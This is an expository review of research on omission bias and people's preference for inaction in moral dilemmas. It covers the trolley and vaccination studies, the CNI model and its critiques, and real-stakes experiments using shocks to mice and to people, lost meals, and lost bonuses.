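The studies behind the average also differ widely. In *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a preliminary poster on the same project, Yeung and colleagues attributed about 94% of the variation to something other than chance. The poster put the average at 0.80, from the same number of samples, so the figure seems to depend a good deal on which effects researchers include and how they combine them. The project's inclusion rules also exclude trolley dilemmas and other cases in which action and inaction harm different people, so the average of 0.45 doesn't show how many people would refuse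 to divert a train from one victim to another.

### Why inaction seems better

Causation was the explanation participants gave most clearly. In the first tennis experiment, 26 students judged silence less harshly and gave a clear answer about cause. Of these, 22 said that John did more to cause the stomach ache by recommending the dressing than by staying silent, and that this justified the different ratings. One wrote that a silent John doesn't plant the seed, "he just lets it grow". People can invent such reasons after the fact, so these answers alone do not show that beliefs about cause produced the ratings.

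Spranca and colleagues varied what would have happened if the person had been absent. A soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it there. In the other, his body blocks the signal and he stays where he is. He does nothing in either ending, but in the first the message would have been lost even if he had been absent. Fourteen of 27 students thought it worse to block the signal, and none thought the opposite. In a follow-up that asked for direct comparisons, 7 of 20 people made this distinction, after the researchers excluded 12 others who saw no relevant moral differences in any of the stories.

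Under this explanation, a person with one button can do nothing and think of the result as not really theirs, which is harder when they have to press one of two buttons. If people care about not being involved, changing the format should change some choices, even among people who fully understand the question.

Expected regret is another possible cause. In an older experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two investors lose the same amount, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. Participants expected the one who switched to feel worse. *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1995) tested the role of regret in the vaccination problem by varying what the decision maker would find out later. People tolerated less risk from the vaccine when the decision maker would learn how the choice had turned out. Learning the outcome doesn't save anyone, so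 this is good evidence that people were partly protecting themselves from regret.

But regret doesn't always favour inaction. A parent can also dread losing a child to a disease that a vaccine would have prevented, and Connolly and Reb found that regret led some people to favour vaccination and others to oppose it. Participants in the replication thought that the silent wrongdoers regretted their behaviour slightly more than the active ones, although the difference in the tennis story could have been due to chance. But Jamison and colleagues asked whether a person who meant to do harm was sorry, which differs from a parent's fear of making a mistake.

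Regret may in turn depend on what people consider normal. Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986 that a bad result hurts more when it follows something unusual, because people can easily imagine the usual thing happening instead. In their example, people expect a driver who has an accident on the way home to feel worse if he took a new route for a change of scenery than if he took his regular one. Doing nothing often seems like the normal choice, so people may feel less regret when harm follows from it.

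Inaction isn't always the normal choice, though. Feldman and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Miller never explained why it should be. They describe later experiments in which a loss had already occurred, so people expected the decision maker to respond, and the usual difference in regret shrank or reversed. The idea also fits Ritov and Baron's finding that people favour action when the decision maker is responsible for those affected, since a person in charge is expected to act. However, a researcher who decides what was normal only after seeing the results could make this explanation fit almost anything.

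People may also take the result of doing nothing as their starting point. Harm from acting then feels like a loss, and harm from not acting feels like a missed gain, which usually hurts less. In the medical decision, students gave a neutral rating of zero to doing nothing 18 times and to the treatment 7 times, which weakly supports this explanation. Spranca and colleagues doubt that it explains why some students chose the more dangerous option.

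### Whether omission bias is a mistake

Jonathan Baron, who co-wrote both of the original papers, thinks that people who know the consequences of each option should treat equal outcomes equally. He and Ritov imagine a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Each member of the population is twice as likely to die if the decision maker does nothing, so each would want the decision maker to act. Someone who refuses because killing five would feel worse puts their own feelings ahead of other people's lives.

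The philosophers Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn held that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Foot argued that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. A rescuer may leave one person to die in order to reach five others in time, but may not drive over someone lying in the road to reach the five, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. Quinn defended this view by arguing that a person's life belongs to that person. If others could kill him whenever this saved more lives, his life would in effect be at their disposal.

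Quinn thought that keeping still sometimes counts as doing harm rather than allowing it. He imagined a train that runs by itself towards five people who need rescue, with someone trapped on the track ahead. In Quinn's view, a person at the controls who lets the train run on because he wants it to reach the five is doing harm even though he never moves, and presenting his choice as pressing a button or waiting would not excuse him.

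Baron and his co-authors reply that arguments for the distinction rest on the same intuitions about cases that are in dispute. Many of the cases also differ in ways other than act versus omission. Shooting one prisoner because a dictator threatens to shoot ten, for example, would encourage other dictators to make such threats, which is a reason to refuse even if acts are no worse than omissions. The reply also borrows an argument from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought the main difference between acts and omissions is that there are few ways to cause a harm and many ways to fail to prevent it, and who saw no moral importance in the number of ways.

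But Baron assumes that only consequences matter. Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps people from achieving their goals, including unselfish ones. Whether omission bias fits that definition depends on whether not killing anyone can itself be a goal, and Foot and Quinn would say that it can.

Baron's argument is strongest for the vaccination of one's own child. The same child faces both risks, so vaccinating does not sacrifice one person for another, and Quinn's objection barely applies. It applies better to a compulsory programme, which kills some children who would have lived in order to save others. If the students had reasoned as Quinn does, they should have set stricter limits for the law than for their own child. Their limits were almost the same, although 24 students are too few to rule out a modest difference.

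The tennis story is much weaker evidence that the tendency is a mistake. John wrongs his opponent in every ending, but he actively causes the harm only when he recommends the dressing, so Foot could accept the harsher rating as correct. Even Spranca and colleagues allow that people might make better moral judgments overall by respecting the distinction between action and inaction than by trying to work out the consequences each time, though they think this unlikely.

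The stories also don't show whether a person who declines to act is following a moral rule or just dislikes acting. Researchers have built models to separate these two explanations, and *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) criticises one of these models.

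## Dilemmas that reverse which option requires action

The most famous dilemma about killing and letting die, the *trolley problem*, cannot show whether people who refuse to kill are following a moral rule or dislike taking action. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts it to another track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge version, pushing a man off a bridge kills him but stops the trolley. Psychologists call killing the one person the *utilitarian* choice, because more people live, and refusing the *deontological* choice, because it obeys a rule against killing.

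In both versions, saving more lives requires acting, and obeying the rule against killing requires doing nothing. Someone who refuses to pull the lever may think killing is wrong or be reluctant to intervene in anything. Someone who pulls it may care about the five people or just prefer to act.

Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a reversed footbridge story, in which the most people survive if the participant does nothing. The man is about to fall in front of the trolley by accident. His death would save the five, but the participant can grab his arm. A participant who puts the man's life first would refuse to push him in the original story and would grab his arm in this one. One who dislikes acting would neither push him nor grab his arm. Researchers have also given reversed dilemmas to language models.

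In *Utilitarian preferences or action preferences?*, Crone and Laham (2017) ran two studies that separated people's moral code from their willingness to act. People's general tendency to endorse action predicted their answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem about as well as their preference for one moral code, such as saving the most lives. Crone and Laham conclude that the standard dilemmas are poor indicators of moral preferences.

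Their result is about differences between people, so it doesn't show that a dislike of acting causes half of all refusals. If everyone disliked acting equally, that dislike could cause many refusals without helping to predict who refuses.

### The CNI model

Another flaw in the trolley problem is that concern for outcomes and respect for rules always favor opposite choices. For example, people with more psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice the one person. It seems likelier that they care less than others about killing than that they care more about saving the five.

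In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix both flaws by writing each dilemma in four versions. They then fitted a model with three parameters, each between 0 and 1: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

The first set had 24 stories built from six dilemmas, all inspired by real events. One dilemma comes from the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014. Americans argued fiercely over whether to bring him home for treatment. In the story, the participant runs a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student has caught a rare virus.

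| Version | What the director can do | Better consequences | Moral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing for a large benefit | Give the student a medicine that stops the virus spreading but will kill her; the virus is deadly to children and old people | Act | Don't act |
| Killing for a small benefit | Give her the same medicine; the virus only causes stomach cramps in others | Don't act | Don't act |
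| Rescue at a small cost | Take her out of quarantine for treatment that she needs to survive, and risk spreading a virus that causes cramps | Act | Act |
| Rescue at a large cost | Take her out for the same treatment, and risk spreading a virus that is deadly to children and old people | Don't act | Act |

Participants have to answer every question, so they cannot choose inaction by staying silent. In these stories "yes" always means acting, so a person who tends to say yes to any question will look like someone who prefers action.

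The model is a tree with three branching points. With probability C, the participant gives the answer with the better consequences. If that doesn't happen, then with probability N she gives the answer that the norm favours. If neither happens, she declines to act with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Adding up the branches that end in action gives the probability of acting in each version:

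killing for a large benefit = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

killing for a small benefit = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

rescue at a small cost = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

rescue at a large cost = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Two imaginary participants, Ruth and Ian, are equally sensitive to consequences (C = 0.2). Ruth cares a lot about norms and has no preference for inaction (N = 0.75, I = 0.5). Ian pays no attention to norms but dislikes acting (N = 0, I = 0.875). Ruth's chance of killing for a large benefit is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 30%. Ian's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.125, also 30%.

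| Version | Ruth acts | Ian acts |
|---|---|---|
| Killing for a large benefit | 30% | 30% |
| Killing for a small benefit | 10% | 10% |
| Rescue at a small cost | 90% | 30% |
| Rescue at a large cost | 70% | 10% |

The trolley problem corresponds to the top row, where Ruth and Ian look the same. An older method called process dissociation adds the second row, and they still look the same. Only the rescue stories show that Ruth is following norms and Ian is avoiding action.

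Researchers calculate the parameters from the percentages. Ruth kills 20 percentage points more often when the benefit is large, so C is 0.2. She rescues at a large cost 60 points more often than she kills for a small benefit, so N is 0.6 divided by 0.8 (1 − C), or 0.75. I is then calculated from what remains. Real answers never fit this neatly, so researchers find the values that come closest to the observed answers and check how large the mismatch is. A mismatch could arise if consequences matter more in the killing stories than in the rescue stories, because the equations allow only one value of C for both.

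An I of 0.5 means no preference between acting and not acting, because consequences favour acting in two of the four versions and not acting in the other two, and so do norms. The answers that consequences or norms settle therefore split evenly between acting and not acting. If the remaining answers also split evenly, the person acts in half of the versions on average, as Ruth does. Ian acts in only 20%. An I below 0.5 would mean a preference for action.

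A high I can still have little effect on choices. If Ruth had Ian's I of 0.875, her overall rate of acting would fall only from 50% to 42.5%, because consequences or norms determine 80% of her answers.

### What changes the preference for inaction

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants in all. The table shows some of the averages they calculated. A positive correlation means a stronger preference for inaction.

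| Comparison | Correlation with I | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what one would do, compared with judging whether an act is acceptable | 0.215 | 0.094 to 0.330 |
| Women compared with men | 0.272 | 0.061 to 0.460 |
| More psychopathic traits | −0.163 | −0.213 to −0.113 |
| More careful reflection | −0.001 | −0.080 to 0.078 |
| Reading the story in a foreign language | 0.017 | −0.089 to 0.122 |

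The first row is the most relevant to button dilemmas, because pressing a button is a decision rather than a judgment of someone else. A correlation of 0.215 corresponds to a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. People who said what they would do were also less sensitive to norms than people who judged acceptability. In the trolley problem, these two differences would have opposite effects and could cancel out, which may be why earlier comparisons of decisions and judgments gave inconsistent results.

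Yeung and colleagues found the reverse for omission bias, which was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions. But they measured how much worse people think it is to cause harm by acting, while the measure I is based on how often people decline to act, including when acting would save someone. Part of the difference in I may come from the question people are asked. A person can think giving the medicine is acceptable but be unwilling to give it. If researchers count "acceptable" as a vote for acting, judgments will give a lower I than decisions even if people feel the same about omissions in both.

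The extra versions help explain why people with more psychopathic traits are willing to push the man off the bridge. These people were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.454) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.147), so their willingness doesn't seem to come from greater concern for the five.

The evidence for some other influences comes from only one or two studies. A stressful laboratory task raised I among Chinese students, and students under chronic stress also had a higher I. Japanese participants had a higher I than Americans in two comparisons. In two studies, I rose when participants had to do another mental task at the same time, although the average effect across all studies of reflection is close to zero. Alcohol made no significant difference in an experiment with 329 Polish participants. Some researchers have suggested that using a foreign language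 makes people more utilitarian, but the two preregistered studies in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) had inconsistent results.

These comparisons show which groups lean further towards inaction, but not whether any group prefers inaction to action. For example, groups with an I of 0.40 and 0.45 would differ by as much as groups at 0.60 and 0.65, even though both groups in the first pair prefer action.

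The I score is also the least reliable of the three measures. When American participants answered the dilemmas again a month later, their two I scores correlated at only 0.41, compared with 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. In a Polish study of 702 people, those with higher I scores were less willing to push the man off the footbridge. But the I score did not significantly predict whether they would pull the lever, the version closest to pressing a button. Either a dislike of acting has little to do with refusing to pull the lever, or the I score was too noisy to show the connection.

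### Objections to the model

Baron and Goodwin object that the model depends on some very odd answers. When the benefit of killing is small, consequences and norms both oppose acting. When the cost of rescue is small, both favour it. Baron and Goodwin call an answer "perverse" if it goes against both. The equations can be rearranged to show how much I depends on such answers:

I = refusals to rescue at a small cost ÷ (refusals to rescue at a small cost + killings for a small benefit)

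For Ian this is 70 ÷ (70 + 10), or 0.875, and for Ruth it is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. For a participant who never gave a perverse answer, the calculation would be zero divided by zero, so I would have no value. Gawronski and Ng concede that the model cannot estimate I reliably for such people. They dislike the word "perverse", though, and point out that a person may refuse an easy rescue because she prefers inaction.

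She may also refuse because she has understood the story differently. Baron and Goodwin think that the perverse answers depend on ambiguity about which norm applies or which outcome is worse. A participant might leave the student in quarantine because she thinks a hospital director has a duty to enforce it. Another might do the same because she doubts that cramps are the worst the virus will cause. Both answers raise I, although the first follows a norm and the second weighs consequences. A trait such as psychopathy could also seem to affect I when it really affects how people interpret the stories.

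Swapping action and inaction also tends to change other details of the story. In the killing stories, the medicine stops the virus from spreading, whereas in the rescue stories, taking the student out of quarantine only creates a considerable risk that it will spread. Gawronski and Ng describe four experiments, with 1,100 British participants, in which people were less sensitive to consequences when an outcome "might" happen than when it "will". This difference in certainty could therefore affect the answers, even though the researchers meant to change only the norm and the size of the benefit.

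Gawronski's group replies that the parameters describe how answers change from one version to another, whatever participants are thinking. An answer can conform to a norm the person never considered. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it weakens the conclusions. If I is only a pattern of answers, a high I doesn't show a dislike of acting, which was one of the two explanations the model was supposed to tell apart.

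The group also checked whether each of the six original dilemmas worked as intended, and five did. In the sixth, a story about an abduction, changing the norm had no significant effect in any of eight studies, according to *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, a 2025 study that used the same test. Gawronski's group advised researchers to drop that dilemma. With newer additions, the set now has 11 dilemmas, each in four versions. The check shows that people respond to the changes in the stories on average, but not that every participant accepts the stated facts.

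The order of the tree is also disputed. A tree that puts norms (N) before consequences (C) fits the data equally well. For Ruth, the reordered tree gives C = 0.5 and N = 0.6 instead of C = 0.2 and N = 0.75, although her answers are the same. Neither pair of numbers therefore shows that Ruth cares a certain amount more about norms than about consequences.

Baron and Goodwin claimed that reversing the order of C and N could reverse the findings. According to Gawronski and Ng, Baron and Goodwin had compared different orders using an entirely different model. When Gawronski's group reanalysed the 2017 data with N first, all the original results held. The order does not affect I, because I depends only on the balance between the two kinds of perverse answer.

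Researchers can avoid the tree by using a simpler method, the CAN algorithm. The score for consequences is the rate of acting when benefits are large minus the rate when they are small. The score for norms is the same kind of difference between the two kinds of norm, and the score for action is the overall rate of acting. Ruth scores 20 points for consequences, 60 for norms and 50% for action, while Ian scores 20, 0 and 20%. These scores are easier to understand than the parameter I, but they are often correlated, so an effect on one can show up as a false effect on another.

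### When killing is worse than failing to save

The CNI model uses one value of N for both killing and rescue, so it assumes that the norm against killing influences people exactly as much as the norm in favour of saving lives. This assumption, called *invariance*, would fail for anyone who agrees with Philippa Foot that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Imagine a participant called Faye who agrees with Foot. Her C is 0.2 and she has no preference for inaction, so her true I is 0.5. Her N is 0.8 for killing and 0.4 for rescue. She will kill 28% of the time for a large benefit and 8% for a small one. She will rescue 76% of the time at a small cost and 56% at a large one. The standard model reproduces all four figures exactly with a single N of 0.6 and an I of 0.75, so a researcher using it would wrongly conclude that Faye has a strong preference for inaction.

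Gawronski and Ng answer a related criticism by saying that the model does allow for this asymmetry, because it appears in the I parameter. That is true, but the parameter then combines a special objection to killing with a plain reluctance to act, the same two explanations that the trolley problem fails to separate.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2023), in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, tested the assumption by letting participants skip a dilemma. The skipped answers provide enough extra information to estimate N separately for killing and for rescue. The two values differed, and the norm in favour of saving people had the stronger influence, contrary to what Foot's view would suggest. If the same is true in the original task, the standard model underestimates how inclined people are towards inaction.

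Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggested that people may feel a particularly strong duty to stop someone else from doing harm. Gawronski and Ng answer that most of the rescue stories have no wrongdoer to stop, yet showed the same pattern. They suspect that the option to skip distorted the results, since 74% of skips came from versions where norms and consequences conflict. They also think the finding is hard to reconcile with research on omission bias. But they accept that invariance may well fail in the original task, and they are working on a method that doesn't assume it.

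In *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026), Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer extend the model to people who feel torn between the two moral views and use an argument task to draw out participants' considered opinions. This could matter for estimates of inaction, because a person who cannot decide between two principles may do nothing without objecting to acting.

A further model, proCNI, varies the default instead of the norm. In the hospital story, the fatal medicine might already be on the student's schedule, and she will receive it unless the director cancels it. Following the rule against killing then requires the director to step in, while a director who dislikes interfering lets the medicine go ahead. In proCNI, I measures this reluctance to interfere, which Gawronski and Ng call inertia. The original model also has a parameter named I, but this one is closer to status quo bias than to omission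 bias. However, all the proCNI dilemmas involve a forbidden act, so the model's N cannot separate respect for the norm from a general reluctance to act.

### What an equal-harm trial adds

In every version of a CNI dilemma, one option has better consequences than the other, so researchers have to estimate the influence of consequences before they can draw conclusions about inaction. An equal-harm trial avoids this step. Suppose a train is heading towards one worker, and pressing a button diverts it towards another. The experimenter randomly decides which worker stands on which track. If 80% of participants don't press the button, the number of deaths cannot be the reason. The 80% figure also doesn't depend on the order of the CNI model's processing tree or on perverse answers to other dilemmas. Dickinson's payoff trolley, a version of the dilemma in which choices affect payoffs, includes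 trials of this kind.

Even when both options cause equal harm, a participant who waits may be avoiding the button, or may be following a moral rule against sending a train towards someone who was safe. A researcher could separate these reasons by keeping the harm equal and changing the format. One group would press the button or wait, and another would have to press either "Divert" or "Maintain Route". Someone who objects to redirecting the train can avoid doing so in either group. If 80% wait in the first group and 80% press "Maintain Route" in the second, a dislike of pressing buttons explains very little. If only 50% press "Maintain Route", the preference came from the format. If 65% do, the format accounts for half of the first group's 30-point lean above an even split. That half includes the effect of any participants who waited because they weren't paying attention.

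Even a very lopsided result may reflect a weak preference for waiting. A person who thinks the two deaths are equally bad has no moral reason to choose either, so saving a little effort is enough to make her wait. To measure the preference, a researcher has to make waiting more harmful. If it takes two deaths from waiting against one from pressing to get half of the participants to press the button, the typical participant treats one death through action as about as bad as two through inaction. If half of them press as soon as waiting does slightly more harm, the preference affects the typical participant's choice only when the harms are nearly equal.

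Students' responses to Spranca and colleagues' story about the mechanic fit a common but weak preference for inaction. Most thought switching the train was worse than doing nothing when three men would be in danger either way, but hardly any would leave three men in danger to avoid switching the train towards two.

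## Pressing a button when the victims are real

The students who ranked the mechanic's choices knew that the workmen did not exist. Researchers cannot put lives at risk to find out whether people would choose the same way with a real train, so they have used smaller harms, such as electric shocks, missed meals and lost money. These experiments test whether people do what they say they would do. Unlike a questionnaire, some of them also have a time limit, and one of the outcomes happens automatically if the participant doesn't respond before it runs out.

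### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory at Ghent University in Belgium. Each student saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A laptop showed a 20-second timer. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when the timer reached zero, unless the student pressed a button that sent the current to the single mouse instead. The experimenter started the timer and stayed in the background. The threat was fake, and no mouse received a shock.

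Of the students who had the mice in front of them, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the same situation, and 66% of them said they would press it.

In the laboratory, students could press a button or do nothing, so a student who froze or couldn't decide was counted with those who refused on principle to hurt the single mouse. The written version required an answer either way, so nobody was counted as refusing just because they were slow. This difference should have made inaction more common in the laboratory, but it was less common. The default can't have attracted many students, unless something else about the laboratory, perhaps the setting, pushed them harder towards pressing. Although the experimenter told students to choose freely, someone who is led to a single button and told what it does may feel that they are there to press it.

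About 30 students let the timer run out, and some may have guessed that no shock was coming. Another student left when the experimenter revealed the set-up, and the researchers did not count this as a choice.

Afterwards, the students rated how sure they had been that the shocks were fake, from 0% (certain the shocks would come) to 100% (certain they would not). The average was 55%. Bostyn and his co-authors think the set-up was convincing, because only 12 students had been completely sure the shocks were fake and most had felt very uncomfortable. The average is weaker support for this, since it means that a typical student thought a trick was about as likely as not. However, the students gave this rating after the timer had run out without a shock, which may have made the trick seem more obvious than it had been. Leaving out the 12 students who had been certain did not change the results.

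Before the laboratory visit, the students rated ten written dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. Their ratings did not significantly predict who would press the real button, although such ratings did predict how the other group answered the written mouse question. However, students who approved of sacrificing one to save several pressed the real button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable. Psychopathic traits were associated with approval of sacrifice in the written dilemmas, but they did not predict who pressed.

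### What the critics disputed

Evans and Brandt (2019) objected to the claim that written dilemmas predict imagined choices but not real ones. Only the link with imagined choices was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point but replied that the experiment was too small for this test, with less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and that the question was still open. The gap between 84% and 66% remained in the new analysis.

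The students had rated both how acceptable it was to sacrifice the one and how acceptable it was to refuse. In a reanalysis, Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene subtracted one rating from the other and found a link between the difference and the students' real choices that fell just short of statistical significance. Bostyn and Roets answered that the subtraction throws away information, since a student who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as one who finds neither acceptable. They also thought a link this weak would hardly change their conclusion.

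According to the same reply, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) didn't contest the findings. They argued that written dilemmas are worth studying even if they don't predict behaviour, because few people ever face such a dilemma but many judge those who do. This is a good defence of research on moral judgment, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how many people would press a real button.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected to the fake shocks. Students who know about famous deceptive experiments may not believe what an experimenter tells them, and their discomfort is poor evidence that they believed it. Bostyn and Roets replied, correctly for this experiment, that real shocks would not have made the students any less suspicious while the timer was running, but accepted that deceiving students can make them more suspicious in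 later experiments.

### Meals for children in Uganda

Colman and his co-authors also pointed to an experiment of their own, which used no deception and had the opposite result. In *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014), British and Chinese participants were told that five children in a Ugandan orphanage would each lose a meal that the researchers had set aside for them. If the participant clicked a switch, one other child would lose a meal instead.

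| Experiment | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Lost meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Lost meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

People acted more often than the written answers suggested when the victims were mice, and less often when children would lose meals. Colman and colleagues think the mouse result may be due to people predicting their own behaviour badly in emotional situations. A student who imagines giving a shock may overestimate how bad it will feel. That could explain why more students pressed the button than said they would, but it doesn't explain why people acted less often in the meals experiment.

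Bostyn and Roets see the two dilemmas as very different. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children gained food overall whatever the participant did. The children were on another continent, and the effect came weeks later. The mice were in the room and faced immediate pain. Any of these differences could matter, as could the difference between mice and children. No experiment has changed them one at a time, so nobody can adjust a questionnaire percentage to estimate what people would really do.

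The 31-point gap between British and Chinese participants doesn't measure how much they differ in their preference for inaction either, because the meals experiment has the same flaw as the trolley problem. The Chinese participants who left the switch alone may have thought it wrong to take a meal from a child who was going to get one.

Colman and colleagues describe a later version in which participants could save the five meals by dragging a photo of a single child into the path of the threat. Fewer people thought this was permissible than clicking the switch, but there was no significant difference in how many people did each. The difference in moral judgment therefore did not clearly carry over into behaviour.

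### Electric shocks to people

The Ghent group later replaced the mice with people and made the shocks real. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) covers two studies with 794 participants. Two people working with the researchers would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to a third. To redirect it, participants walked up to the third person, looked them in the eyes and pressed a button on the person's shoulder, Dries Bostyn writes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay about the research.

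Participants who did nothing therefore avoided an awkward walk as well as a decision. The walk doesn't seem to have mattered much, because physical distance from the targets had no significant effect on choices. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier report on 438 participants, likewise found that people acted the same way whether they had to shock the third person up close or could do it from a distance. The targets' gender made no significant difference either.

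Participants had answered a set of written dilemmas two weeks earlier. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes these answers as moderate predictors of the real choice, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". Both descriptions imply a stronger link than the mouse experiment found.

Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same decision again. About a third changed their choice, and most of them wanted to share the pain fairly, so that the same people didn't suffer twice.

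Bostyn doesn't say in the essay how many people redirected the shock, but he does say that the first decision was no help in predicting the second. That allows a rough guess. Suppose that the same share of people, p, redirected the shock each time, and that the two decisions were unrelated. The share who switched would then be

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This equals one third when p is about 0.79 or about 0.21, so nearly four in five participants probably chose the more popular option each time. The calculation doesn't show which option that was, and it would be inaccurate if the share changed between rounds. Redirecting the shock seems more likely to have been the popular option, since 84% pressed the button in the mouse experiment.

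The switching also shows how easily a researcher could misread inaction. Suppose a participant shocks the third person in the first round and does nothing in the second. An observer who saw only the second round might conclude that she dislikes acting or objects to sacrificing one person for two, when she may have thought the third person had suffered enough. A participant who does nothing in the first round and acts in the second has no absolute rule against redirecting a shock, though he may still prefer not to.

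Some participants gave reasons that fit the usual theories, such as wanting fewer people to suffer or refusing to cause harm. Some thought that two people in pain at least had each other's company. Others wanted to avoid responsibility. One said that fate had decided where people sat, and added, "I did not want to be responsible for who was the victim."

In this experiment, people who refused to cause harm and people who refused to decide who suffers both did nothing. A two-button format could separate them, because someone who wants no part in choosing the victim would object even to pressing a button marked "Leave as it is". The more people did nothing to avoid choosing, the more a two-button format should change the results.

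### Money on the tracks

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) describes an online experiment with 301 people that included equal-harm trials. Each participant had a $1 bonus. Pictures showed other participants' bonuses as money bags on a main track and a side track. Participants could choose "Do nothing", which destroyed the bags on the main track, or "Pull the lever", which destroyed those on the side track.

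Each track held zero, one, three or five bags, in every combination except zero on both, which makes 15 scenarios. At the end, a random draw put people into groups and picked one scenario and one decision-maker for each group. The decision-maker always kept their own dollar, but the others kept or lost theirs depending on the decision.

In six scenarios, pulling the lever saved more money than it destroyed. Only about 5% of people, 14 in all, did nothing in at least one of them. That total is calculated from the shares Dickinson reports, which are 2.6% for people with more of the "dark" personality traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, and 6.8% for people with less.

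More people made the opposite mistake and pulled the lever when this destroyed more money. In the scenarios with unequal numbers of bags on the two tracks and at least one bag on each, 261 people always chose the option that destroyed fewer bags. At most 14 of the other 40 can have wrongly done nothing, so at least 26 wrongly pulled the lever at least once. Omission bias would instead lead more people to wrongly do nothing. Carelessness is a likely cause, because both mistakes were more common among people who scored low on a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

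Three scenarios were equal-harm trials (ties), with one, three or five bags on each track. People rarely pulled the lever in these. Dickinson's tables don't include the exact share, but it can be estimated from the overall total. Participants pulled the lever in about 41% of all their choices. A person who always saved the most money would pull it in 6 of the 15 scenarios (40%) if they never pulled it in a tie, and in 9 (60%) if they always did. Even under the assumptions that allow the most lever-pulling in ties, participants must have chosen "Do nothing" in more than 80% of them.

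Most participants were therefore unwilling to destroy three people's bonuses to save another three. But when there were five bags on the main track and three on the side track, at least 287 of the 301 pulled the lever. The preference for doing nothing was so weak that nearly everyone acted when it would save two more bonuses than it destroyed.

Participants had to click "Do nothing" to choose it, so they saved no effort by choosing it, and nobody could choose it by failing to respond. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the preference either, because people who scored high on the puzzles were even less likely to pull the lever in a tie. Participants may have disliked redirecting the trolley towards a bonus that was safe. They may also have preferred whichever option was labelled "Do nothing", which Dickinson always listed first. Varying the labels and the order at random would have separated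 these possibilities.

Dickinson also found that people responded more weakly to benefits gained by acting. In his statistical model, each extra bag on the main track raised the chance of pulling the lever by about 18 percentage points, while each extra bag on the side track lowered it by about 27. He attributes the difference to a reluctance to depart from the status quo. This is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the ties. Nearly everyone already pulled the lever when it saved even a little more money, so a larger benefit could change few people's decisions.

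The same people had answered trolley problems about imaginary deaths four to five years before. Those who had always minimised deaths were 13 points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every scenario. Those who had once let more people die by doing nothing were 18 points more likely to let more bonus money be lost by doing nothing, although only 14 people did this in the new experiment. Given the long gap, the hypothetical answers predicted the later choices fairly well.

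A lost dollar is a small harm, though, and higher stakes could strengthen or weaken the preference for inaction. It could be stronger when lives are at stake, because someone with a firm rule against killing may have no rule against destroying a stranger's bonus. But people may also feel unable to stand by when acting would mean three deaths instead of five.

### Letting time run out to avoid punishment

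Dickinson's participants were anonymous and nobody could punish them, but in *The Omission Strategy*, an onlooker could fine some of the people who had the chance to take another person's dollar. The share who took the money by letting a timer run out rose from 28% to 51% when punishment was possible.

Those participants let the timer run out, perhaps because neither of their other options, taking 10 cents or taking 90, seemed reasonable. The researchers ran a second experiment, with 186 people, that added the option of an even split.

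| Choice | Nobody could punish | An onlooker could punish |
|---|---|---|
| Take 10 cents | 6% | 6% |
| Take 50 cents | 32% | 17% |
| Take 90 cents | 41% | 29% |
| Let the timer run out and get 85 cents, leaving the owner nothing | 21% | 49% |

Offering an even split did not remove the effect. Fewer people divided the money evenly when an onlooker could punish them, although the numbers are small enough that this drop could be chance. In a follow-up, participants could leave the owner with nothing and get 85 cents only by selecting that result. Just 13% did so without the threat of punishment and 16% with it. People were therefore attracted by the chance to reach the result without selecting anything, rather than by the result itself.

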